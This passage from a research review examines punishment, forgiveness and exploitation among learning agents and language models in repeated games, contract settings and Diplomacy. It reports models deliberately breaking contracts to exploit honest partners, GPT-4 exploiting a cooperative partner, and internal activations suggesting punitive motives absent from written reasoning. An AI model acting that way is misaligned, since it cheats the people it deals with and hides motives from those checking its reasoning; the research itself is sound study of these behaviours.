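McAvoy and colleagues report that the difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer, and take this as a sign that these people no longer cared about fairness. Deterrence could also explain it, since people may see little point in punishing a program they don't expect to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew they were playing a computer and played for long enough ended up cooperating about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs then earned more, and over half of them finally averaged more than they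 would have from mutual cooperation. Extortion may therefore be more profitable for an AI agent that is open about being an AI than for a person.

Costly punishment doesn't always work against human extortioners either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive than their partner. Many of their partners responded to extortion by defecting, which lowered the partners' own earnings. The extortioners did not become more cooperative over the game's 49 rounds, and in one version they became less cooperative. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players.

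*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

A target can also resist without punishing more severely. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which hold firm against an extortioner instead of adapting to it. An extortioner that learns can then do better by becoming fairer. Similarly, Piche and colleagues saw their exploiter learn to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent.

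McAvoy and colleagues based a learning rule on people's concern for fairness. A learner that follows it tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players are earning about the same, and tries to close the gap when they aren't. In a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. When one of them followed the new rule, most pairs cooperated.

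The rule needs both goals. A learner that optimized only for the total reward cooperated unconditionally and was exploited, like the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards. A learner that optimized only for equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. The rule can resist exploitation destructively, by making a richer partner poorer to close a gap. But it gives the learner no reason to push that partner below equality, a limit that Advantage Alignment lacks.

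### How forgiveness disappears and returns

None of these experiments tracked forgiveness itself during training, but Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) did in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, using a simulated population of 2,500 learners. Each learner's strategy consists of p, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q, its forgiveness, which is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. A player who cooperates loses 0.5 points and gives its partner 1 point.

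All the learners play one another and then adjust p and q in whatever direction most improves their own payoff. They don't look further ahead or try to shape the others' behavior. Each learner's learning rate determines how far it moves at each step.

In this model, being more cooperative raises a player's expected score only if p − q is above 0.5 in the other players' strategies. An extra act of cooperation loses the player 0.5 points, but it raises the partner's chance of cooperating next time by p − q, and the partner's cooperation is worth 1 point to the player.

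The population starts with random strategies, so p − q averages zero and learners do worse by cooperating. Every learner ends up forgiving only one defection in a thousand, the minimum the model allows, whether or not they all learn at the same rate.

The outcome then depends on how many learners still return cooperation. If everyone learns at the same rate, p falls along with q, and everyone ends up always defecting. If learning rates vary, the slow learners barely change early on, while training pushes both probabilities down. By the time they change, most of the others are defecting, and lowering p gains almost nothing against defectors. So the slow learners lose their forgiveness but keep a high p.

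These slow learners make it worthwhile for others to return cooperation. Once most of the population plays something like tit-for-tat, p − q is close to 1, so agents do better by cooperating even after a defection. The population then becomes more forgiving until it reaches generous tit-for-tat, with q at about 0.5 and p − q back at the break-even point.

This is exactly the bound on forgiveness for a patient opponent with these payoffs, so purely selfish learners have reached the most forgiving response that still removes the gain from defecting. If average forgiveness rises above this bound, some learners start to exploit it, which makes the rest less forgiving.

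Wolfe and Plotkin checked that the early phase determines whether a population recovers. If they made all learning rates equal and low once forgiveness had collapsed, a population that had started with varied rates still recovered. A population that had started with equal rates didn't recover, even if they introduced varied rates at that point. They also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, 500 times with varied rates and 500 times with equal rates. The populations recovered every time with varied rates and never with equal ones.

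Adding a little random noise to each learning step also led a population with equal learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat. But two noisy learners still ended up defecting, so population size matters too. Smaller populations gave less predictable results, and with ten learners some recovered while others didn't.

The timing of the recovery matters to a developer as much as the end point, because an agent copied from the population during the unforgiving phase would punish almost every defection, even though continued training would have made it generous. It took about 5,800 steps for all the learners to become fully reciprocal, and average forgiveness was then 0.41. These simple strategies respond only to the partner's last move, so they can't keep punishing an earlier defection. An agent with a longer memory could also learn grim trigger, and the model can't show whether further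 training would make that agent forgive.

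## Rewards and rules for agents that can impose penalties

Some settings, unlike the plain prisoner's dilemma, give an agent two separate ways to respond to a partner who cheats. It can stop cooperating, or it can take a separate action to penalize the partner, usually at some loss to itself. Experiments that separate the two show how much protection each provides. They also show how an agent's reward, or a rule its designers built in, affects how large its penalties are, who receives them and when they stop.

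### Shunning and sanctioning in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate and then all move at once, so a player can promise one move and make another. Units often need support from other players' units to advance, which gives rivals a reason to make agreements.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, added negotiation to agents that already played Diplomacy well. The setup is now dated, because the agents couldn't talk and could only exchange formal contracts for the next turn. Two agents could agree not to attack each other under one protocol, or commit to exact moves under the other. Agents that made contracts and kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate.

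The agents that kept their contracts were also easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues built contract-breakers that signed an agreement and then chose whatever move looked best, assuming that the partner would keep the agreement. The contract-breakers won two to three times as often as those agents.

The researchers then tried two defences. Each begins when a partner breaks a contract and lasts for the rest of the game.

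- A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with that partner.
- A Sanctioning Agent changes its goal. It normally picks moves that maximise Vᵢ, its own chance of winning. After a breach it maximises Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vⱼ is the contract-breaker's chance of winning and α was set at 1.

With α at 1, the agent will lower its own chance of winning whenever doing so lowers the contract-breaker's chance by more. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the contract-breaker 15%, while another gives them 16% and 8%. The first move scores 5 (20 − 15) and the second scores 8 (16 − 8), so the agent chooses the second, giving up 4 percentage points to take 7 from the contract-breaker.

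| Opponents of the contract-breakers | How the contract-breakers did |
|---|---|
| Agents with no defence | Won two to three times as often as their opponents |
| Binary Negotiators | Had a much smaller advantage or none, but could still win more often when few opponents shunned them |
| Sanctioning Agents | Won much less often than their opponents when these were in the majority |
| Sanctioning Agents, facing a contract-breaker that had learned when to cheat | Won 1.0–1.7% more often than their opponents and kept 99.7–99.8% of contracts |

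The contract-breakers in the first three rows cheated whenever it offered the slightest advantage, which triggered the defences early. The one in the last row kept its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating was large and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. In games where it cheated at all, it first did so around turn 82 of 101 under one protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other, and it won just over half of those games.

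Sanctioning clearly gave better protection than shunning against the crude contract-breakers. It is less clear that an agent needs sanctions to keep a more sophisticated partner honest. The careful contract-breaker was trained against Sanctioning Agents, so its record doesn't show what it would have learned from shunning, which also takes away future contracts.

Sanctioning is also more than a defence. In a summary for Google DeepMind, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call shunning "a mild reaction" and the Sanctioning Agent "an opponent with a grudge". That is a fair description of its goal. After a breach the agent counts the partner's loss as a gain, including on the last turn, when there is nothing left to deter. The designers wanted deterrence, and they got it from an objective that fits the definition of vengefulness for the length of one game. (Rewards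 based on relative performance have the same form, but they apply from the start and to everyone.)

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only nearly stable, because agents can gain by giving up sanctions when many partners cheat.

### Penalties driven by envy

An older way to produce agents that punish is to make them dislike being worse off than others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the idea from a well-known model of human fairness in economics. If there are N players and player i earns rᵢ, the agent's reward is

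Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players. The weight α measures dislike of being behind, or envy, and β measures dislike of being ahead, or guilt. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Since players in a long game earn points at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older points counted for less.

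They tested the reward with five agents in an apple-harvesting game like the one Duque and colleagues used for Advantage Alignment. An agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary learning agents harvest too much and ruin the supply, but making one of the five envious was enough to prevent this. Agents that overharvest pull ahead of the envious agent, so it fines them while they are depleting the supply. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

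The group lost a huge amount to fines, and the formula helps explain why. Suppose one player has 10 points and the other four have none. With the weights above, envy lowers each of the four players' totals to −12.5. If one of them fines the player with 10 points, the punisher falls to −1 and the target to −40. The punisher then loses 3.75 to envy of the three bystanders and about 0.5 to guilt, so its total improves from −12.5 to about −5.2. A fine of 11 would have brought the target level with the punisher. The other 39 points of harm lower the punisher's total by only that half point of guilt.

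Envy is also a poor basis for choosing whom to penalize, because a player can be ahead without having done anything wrong. Hughes and colleagues showed this with two players in separate rooms, one of whom started with twice as many apples. The poorer player could press a button that destroyed whatever apples the richer one hadn't yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, even though they gained no apples by doing so and the richer player had done nothing to them.

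Envy limits the duration of punishment better than the Sanctioning Agent's grudge does, because an envious agent has no reason to fine a target again once the target is no longer ahead. But envy only discourages getting ahead, which isn't always what a group needs. In a second game, apples grew only if some agents cleaned a polluted water supply. Envious agents achieved nothing there, because fining an agent for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

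### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

A more recent method, from *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), tries to control all three aspects of punishment directly. It gives each agent a fixed, three-part rule for imposing fines. The agent learns to play the rest of the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that subtracts the fines it receives and the cost of those it imposes.

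**Recognising defection.** Each agent first trains a network to predict what a partner would do if it wanted to hurt the agent as much as possible. The network gives every action open to the partner a probability, and training maximises

−r + κH,

where r is the agent's own reward, H (entropy) measures how evenly the network spreads the probabilities, and κ sets the weight of H. Without the second term, the network would put everything on the single worst action. If the partner has k possible actions, any action with a probability above 1/k counts as a defection. The agent then freezes the network, so its idea of defection can't drift while it learns to play.

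The agent scales the fine by dividing the probability of the partner's actual action by the highest probability of any action. The partner's worst possible action therefore brings the full fine, and milder defections bring a fraction of it. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the agents learned to impose the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing a tenth, and 70% for contributing a fifth.

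**Giving up.** The agent divides the game into windows of equal length and asks after each whether punishment worked. It counts a window as a failure if the partner defected at least as often as in the window before, or about as often as its average so far. Windows with almost no defections never count as failures. The chance that the agent punishes the next defection is

p = 1 − (failed windows / past windows),

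leaving the very first window out of both counts. The second window counts as a success automatically, so p stays at 1 for the first three windows.

The first two parts limit punishment less than they seem to. Severity is relative, so the worst available action gets the full fine even in a game where it does hardly any damage, and the designers have to choose a sensible full fine themselves. The network also counts a partner's action as a defection if it lowers the agent's own reward more than most alternatives would, whether or not the partner gained anything or had a fair claim. If two agents want the same berry and one gets there first, the other may treat that as a defection. Advantage Alignment has a similar weakness, because it also ties the response to the agent's own losses.

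### The public goods game

Tang and colleagues work out how large the fine has to be in a game with five players. Each player has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 3 and divides it equally among all five, regardless of who contributed.

A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back 3/5 of a point from its own contribution, so it loses 0.4. This is true whatever the others do. Now suppose that each of the other four fines a non-contributor δ. Contributing pays better if

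0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0,

which means δ > 0.1.

In simulations, the agents needed somewhat more than this. They cooperated fully with a fine of 0.2 if imposing it cost the punisher no more than 0.4, and with a fine of 0.3 at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Small fines give a weak training signal, and high costs seem to make cooperation harder to learn.

Tang and colleagues set both the fine and its cost to the punisher at 0.7 in their main experiment. A player who keeps its point then gains 0.4 and loses 2.8, seven times as much. The excess comes partly from the number of punishers. Each agent decides on its fine without considering the others' fines, so a fine that would be barely enough from one agent becomes severe when many impose it.

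### Four games and an ablation

Tang and colleagues then tested the method, which they call APC, in four games played on a grid.

- In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2. The full fine was 1.1.
- In the Snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 points and costs the agent that does it 4. The fine was 2.1.
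- In the Stag Hunt, four agents can hunt hares alone for 1 point or join at least one other to hunt a stag for 10 shared points. The fine was 0.4.
- In Foraging, twelve agents collect berries worth 3 points. Some can also pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones to 1. The fine was 0.7.

APC achieved the highest collective reward in Foraging, where the other methods failed to stop agents from taking the forbidden berries. In the first three games, D3C, a method in which agents learn to share rewards, also did fairly well but was slower or less reliable than APC. Under most other methods, agents still behaved selfishly, even though they too could impose fines.

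The researchers also ran an ablation, removing one part of the method at a time. The table gives the collective reward from the game itself.

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

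Fixing the probability at 1 removes the third part of the rule, so the agent never gives up on punishing. This lowered the reward by less than 0.14% in every game. Replacing the trained network with a random one ruined the results, so fining the right actions is essential.

The giving-up rule barely mattered when the agents played copies of themselves. The copies learned to avoid fines and rarely defected, so even an agent that would have punished forever had almost nobody to punish. Tang and colleagues saw the difference when they matched a trained agent with a program that always defects. The agent using the full method punished less and less, while the one using a fixed probability kept punishing at a high rate.

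The scores in the table also leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they would reflect excessive punishment only where it changed how the agents played. A developer who chose between the two versions by collective reward would have no reason to keep the limit on how long punishment lasts. The scores also give no reason to keep the fines proportional, since neither ablation removed the scaling on its own.

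### Paying agents to punish

APC imposes fines by rule because agents are often slow to learn to punish. Punishing immediately lowers the punisher's own reward, while the benefit of better behaviour comes later and is shared by everyone. Tang and colleagues gave agents a separate network for choosing whom to penalise and trained the agents on the group's total reward, but they still didn't learn to penalise effectively. One solution is to reward agents for punishing.

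Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a separate punishment stage after each round. An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. The punisher got points back only if the target had just defected. It got back 7 under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under another, for a net gain of 2.

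These rewards steer punishment towards defectors, because the game determines who defected, but they don't encourage an agent to stop punishing. An agent that earns 2 points for each punishment can go on earning them indefinitely from a partner who keeps defecting.

The population cooperated more when uninvolved agents did the punishing than when the injured party did, but the group's total reward was highest when only the injured party could punish.

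Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents work out for themselves what deserves punishment. In their method, the Classifier Norm Model or CNM, every agent sees all the punishments in the group. It trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish a given piece of behaviour. It then receives a pseudo-reward, meaning a reward that the designers add to the points from the game:

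- +α for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would punish,
- −β for punishing when it predicts that the group wouldn't,
- 0 for not punishing.

In most experiments β was twice α. In two games where a group had to agree on a shared task, such as which colour of berry to plant, CNM agents coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners. They punished as much as the ordinary learners in one game and more in the other, so the improvement came from better-aimed punishment. Which norm a group adopted depended partly on chance, and some groups settled on a colour that none of their members preferred.

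Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after an early stage of training, because otherwise the group's earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. They suggest that agents exploring at random may have kept punishing cooperators, which taught the classifier to recommend doing so. Alternatively, the classifier may have lost what it had learned about how to treat offences that had become rare.

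When Tang and colleagues tried CNM in the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action. They constantly earned pseudo-rewards and never learned to collect coins. The formula may explain why. With only two agents, each agent's punishments make up half the evidence about what the group disapproves of. If the agents punish often enough early on, their classifiers predict disapproval, so further punishment is rewarded and confirms the prediction.

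This is one result in a game much smaller than those CNM was designed for, and it may also depend on how Tang and colleagues built their version. For CNM they cite a different study, *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), where agents don't decide whether to punish because a table of rules shared by the whole group fixes every reward and penalty. But a second method that rewards punishment, LPOLA, also did worse than ordinary selfish learners in three of the four games. Tang and colleagues blame its pseudo-rewards for distracting the agents from the game.

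Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that selfish agents may even punish cooperators to hold them back. As an alternative to penalties, they propose that agents commit before the game to give each other a share of whatever they earn. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma used here hands over 40% of its points, a player who defects against a cooperator keeps 3 of its 5 points, the same as it would have got from mutual cooperation. With any larger share, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This depends on both sides being able to make a binding commitment, and a determined exploiter can refuse to make one.

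### Outlasting the punisher

An agent that stops punishing when punishment fails gives exploiters a reason to hold out. The rule Tang and colleagues used makes it possible to calculate how long an exploiter would have to hold out before the agent stops.

Suppose one player in the public goods game never contributes, while the other four follow APC with a fine of 0.7. After the first three windows, every further window is a failure, so the chance of punishment falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The table compares the exploiter's payoff with what it would earn by contributing, assuming the other four keep contributing.

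| Window | Share of defections each agent punishes | Expected fines per round | Exploiter's gain or loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% | 2.80 | −2.40 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.93 | −0.53 |
| 9 | 14% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.16 | +0.24 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03 | +0.37 |

From the tenth window on, free riding benefits the exploiter, and after 45 windows it has recovered its earlier losses. With a fine of 0.3, recovery takes only 16 windows. So an exploiter can outlast these punishers if it is patient enough, or if its developer programmed it never to give in. An exploiter that learns from its recent rewards is much less likely to last that long. In tests by Tang and colleagues, partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning moved towards cooperation.

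The rule is also stricter with partners that respond to punishment than with those that ignore it. A partner that has almost stopped defecting is certain to be punished for its next defection, while one that has defected a hundred windows in a row faces almost no punishment. This makes sense as deterrence, but it rewards an agent for appearing impossible to influence, much as a bargainer can gain by committing to a demand first.

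A lower limit on the punishment probability would close the gap. With a fine of 0.7, free riding is never profitable if each of the four agents punishes slightly more than one defection in seven. Each agent would lose about 0.1 points a round by punishing at this rate, compared with 0.7 for punishing every time. Against a partner that will never change, however, they would keep losing these points indefinitely and achieve nothing.

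### When withdrawing cooperation is enough

In a two-player game, an agent has a better option once fines have failed. Take the prisoner's dilemma and add a fine of 2.1, just above the 2 points that B gains by defecting against a cooperator. As in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, imposing the fine costs as much as it takes. If B defects in every round, the payoffs are:

| A's response | A's points per round | B's points per round |
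|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates and fines B | −2.1 | 2.9 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Defects and fines B | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Either the fine or withdrawal leaves B with less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. But fining lowers A's payoff further in every round, while withdrawal raises it from 0 to 1. A can therefore keep withdrawing as long as B keeps defecting, and B gains nothing by waiting.

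APC contains no rule for withdrawing cooperation, though an agent that keeps learning against a constant defector might discover one. Tang and colleagues measured how often their agent punished the constant defector, but not how many points each side earned, so their test doesn't show whether the defector kept exploiting the agent.

Withdrawal works less well in a group, because it also hurts bystanders. In the public goods game with one player who never contributes, the other four have these options, again with fines that cost as much as they take:

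| Response of the four contributors | Points for each contributor | Points for the free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Keep contributing | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Keep contributing, and each impose a fine of 0.11 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Keep contributing, and each impose a fine of 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Stop contributing | 0 | 0 |

If everyone contributed, each player would get 2 points. The fine of 0.11 brings the free rider just below that and reduces the others' payoffs only slightly. If the others stop contributing, the free rider loses more, but the whole benefit of the fund is lost. In this case a small penalty is the firmer response, and stopping contributions does more harm than protection requires.

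The four contributors have no selfish reason to withdraw either, because the other three would fine any one of them that did. They would keep contributing while the free rider outlasted their punishment, so withdrawal wouldn't fill the gap left by APC's giving-up rule.

Diplomacy has seven players, but it is closer to the two-player case because its contracts are between pairs. A Binary Negotiator can therefore shun one partner and keep dealing with the rest.

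Developers can't assume that an agent good at cooperating will be good at punishing, or vice versa. In people, the two tendencies seem independent. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* compared people who cooperate when others do with people inclined to free ride. Both groups punished low contributors to a similar degree, and the free riders contributed more when others could punish them.

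### Size, target and duration

The methods differ in what an agent gets out of punishing, which does much to determine how far it goes.

| Method | What the agent gains by responding | Size | Target | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Negotiator | Protection from further broken contracts | Loss of future contracts | Partner that broke a contract | Rest of the game |
| Sanctioning Agent | The partner's lower chance of winning | Any loss greater than its own | Partner that broke a contract | Rest of the game |
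| Envy | A smaller gap | Almost no limit | Anyone who is ahead | Until the target falls behind |
| Payment for punishing defectors | 2 points each time, under the more generous scheme | Fixed by the game | Anyone who has just defected | As long as the target defects |
| CNM | A pseudo-reward each time | No limit on the number of penalties | Whatever the classifier predicts the group would punish | As long as the classifier predicts disapproval |
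| APC | Nothing directly | Up to a fixed fine from each agent | Anyone whose action lowers the agent's reward | Fades if the target doesn't respond |

The Sanctioning Agent and the envious agent are rewarded directly for another agent's loss. Payments and pseudo-rewards make punishing itself rewarding, whatever it achieves. Both arrangements give an agent reasons to keep punishing after the punishment has stopped protecting anyone. The Binary Negotiator and APC follow rules that trigger a response without rewarding it. Those rules can still be too harsh or target the wrong agent, but a designer can correct them by changing a threshold or a fine.

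## How language models respond when they are exploited

Most of the agents in the last two sections learned a single game by playing it thousands of times. The researchers in this section mostly described a game in words to general-purpose language models and asked for a move, without first training the models to resist exploitation.

### Counting retaliation

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a tournament, modelled on Axelrod's, in which language models played against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Games used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as tit-for-tat, and Singh and colleagues describe them as nice, quick to answer a defection, and generous.

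The tournament measures retaliation by how often a player defects in the round after its opponent defected, and forgiveness by how often it cooperates in that round instead. Tit-for-tat therefore scores 100% on retaliation, but so does a strategy that always defects, even though it isn't responding to its opponent. Grim trigger would also score 100%, because the measure covers only the next round.

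The measure also can't distinguish self-protection from punishment, because it counts switching to defection as retaliation, even though that is the least a player can do to protect itself.

Some of the published scores don't fit the definitions. A player must either cooperate or defect after each defection, so the two scores should add up to about 100%. For the random strategy they add up to 81%, and a strategy that always cooperates scores zero on both. Singh and colleagues don't name the language models or give their individual scores, so readers can't tell from the tournament which models retaliate most.

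*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure, which subtracts how often a model cooperates after its partner has cheated it from how often it cooperates after mutual cooperation. On this measure, a constant defector scores 0, tit-for-tat scores 1, and generous tit-for-tat that forgives one third of defections scores 0.67.

Five small open models played against the extortionate and generous programs that people had played against in a study by Hilbe and colleagues. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs.

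| Model | Drop in cooperation after a betrayal | Extra cooperation with generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Qwen nearly always stopped cooperating after a betrayal, while Llama cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call behaviour like Llama's "passive compliance". It can make sense, because cooperation is the most profitable reply to an extortioner.

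Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Their games against extortionate programs tended to end near mutual defection. This doesn't show that the models held a grudge, because after both players defect in a round, an extortionate program never cooperates until the other player has.

The generous programs defect only after the model has defected, so when one of them "betrays" a cooperating model, it is punishing an earlier defection. A model that then stops cooperating is retaliating against that punishment. Each model's single score combines these cases with responses to unprovoked betrayals.

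Jung and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder that the move with the best immediate payoff may not give the best total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous programs rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its drop in cooperation after a betrayal stayed almost the same, at 0.91. At least in this model, cooperating more with generous partners didn't require being more lenient after a betrayal. The reminder did little for Llama.

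### Broken contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested much stronger models in a setting closer to business. A customer and a caterer carry out a contract over 11 weeks, with payment and delivery in alternating weeks. Either side can break the contract, no court enforces it, and the two can't talk after signing.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each carried out 180 ready-made contracts in both roles. One scripted partner never paid or delivered anything. Another kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with the model for good.

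When a partner broke the contract first, the models responded by breaking it too in 89.5–100% of the relevant games. They differed in how quickly they stopped performing:

| Model | Turns in which it still complied after a breach, as customer | The same, as supplier | Average loss to the exploiter, as supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first, as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 9.9% | 19.6 | 41.7% |
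| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.8% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0 | 28.9% |

The last column covers games against the partner that kept its word. A program designed to comply broke the contract in only 2.8% of these games, because of bad luck with prices or deliveries. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived.

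The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. The prompt had simply told the models to maximise their own returns. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models usually earned less as a result.

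A model that is easy to exploit can also be prone to exploiting others. Claude was the slowest to stop serving a partner that cheated it, and as a supplier it was also the most likely to cheat an honest partner.

None of this is evidence of vengefulness, because a customer who stops paying a caterer that delivers nothing saves money, and the game has no separate action for hurting the other side. The experiment also can't measure forgiveness, since neither scripted partner ever breaks the contract and then starts honoring it again.

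### Forgiving a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had older OpenAI models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the researchers changed the order and names of the options.

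Either grim trigger or greed could produce these moves. With the tournament's payoffs, defecting against a cooperator for nine rounds earns 45 points, while cooperating earns 27. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which suggests that it was exploiting the partner.

When researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3, even though continued defection would have earned it more. So greed alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4 may have treated the other player's defection as an accident, or taken the remark as a hint that the researchers wanted it to forgive.

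In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) staged a betrayal with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two firms each choose a quantity to produce, and each unit earns a profit of 15 minus the total quantity. If each firm produces 3.75, each earns 28.1, the best they can do together. If each considers only its own profit in the current round, each produces 5 and earns 25.

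After the agents had settled on 3.75, the researchers forced one of them up to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other raised its quantity to 5. The formula shows how much of this response was self-protection:

| Agent's quantity when its partner produces 5.625 | Agent's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keeps cooperating) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 4.69 (most profitable reply) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
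| 5.00 (what the agent chose) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

Most of the harm to the partner was a by-product of the agent protecting its own profit. The agent also gave up 0.1 of its profit to reduce its partner's by another 1.8, but it may have done so only because it preferred a round number. The response was proportionate, since the partner gained 3.5 by cheating and, at these quantities, one round of the response leaves it 3.5 below its cooperative profit.

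The researchers then had the partner make a concession by cutting its quantity to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. It could have exploited the concession by producing 6.25, which would have earned it 39.1 instead of 32.8 if the partner had stayed at 2.5. In the final round of a separate run, an agent simply chose its most profitable quantity. Yao and colleagues conclude from this choice and the agents' reasoning that agents stop punishing when there is no future cooperation to protect.

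This behaviour is firm by the three questions at the start of this report. But the evidence is a few illustrative runs, and one of the study's prompts tells agents to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one, so following that prompt shows only that a model can be firm when told to be.

### Retaliation by mistake

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined the reasoning a model writes before it moves. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, play 250 prisoner's dilemma games against five fixed strategies. They split its reasoning into sentences and, after each one, asked the model which strategy it was facing and what it would do.

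Reasoning made the model worse at playing against tit-for-tat. The average probability it gave to cooperating, the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects and kept defecting in return. In 95% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying its opponent's strategy, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier in the same chain of reasoning.

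Some of this confusion was unavoidable, since the model saw only the last ten rounds. If both sides have defected in all ten, a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player look identical, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate once.

In the prompt, the chance of another round was 70%. Returning to cooperation with a tit-for-tat player therefore earns 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 for defecting until the end. Cooperating once with a constant defector loses 1 point. Trying cooperation once therefore raises the expected score if there is more than about a 21% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat.

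A model that misjudges its partner can keep punishing them when they are ready to cooperate, even though this hurts its own results. An observer who saw only the moves could easily mistake this for a grudge.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activations favour, including words the model never writes. Against tit-for-tat, the activations favoured words such as "punish", "retaliation" and "vengeance" in 70% of reasoning segments, compared with 56% against a constant defector. In 71% of rounds, the activations favoured such words but the model wrote none of them.

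These words don't prove that the model wanted to punish its partner. The list also includes "punished", so the model may have been worrying that its partner would retaliate. But because the internal words differ from the written ones, a tester can't rule out a punitive motive just by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Penalties without self-protection

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment by an observer who had nothing of her own to protect. One player divided 30 points between himself and a receiver. The observer, who had 10 points, could then pay between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The players were anonymous and met only once. Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 participants simulated with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

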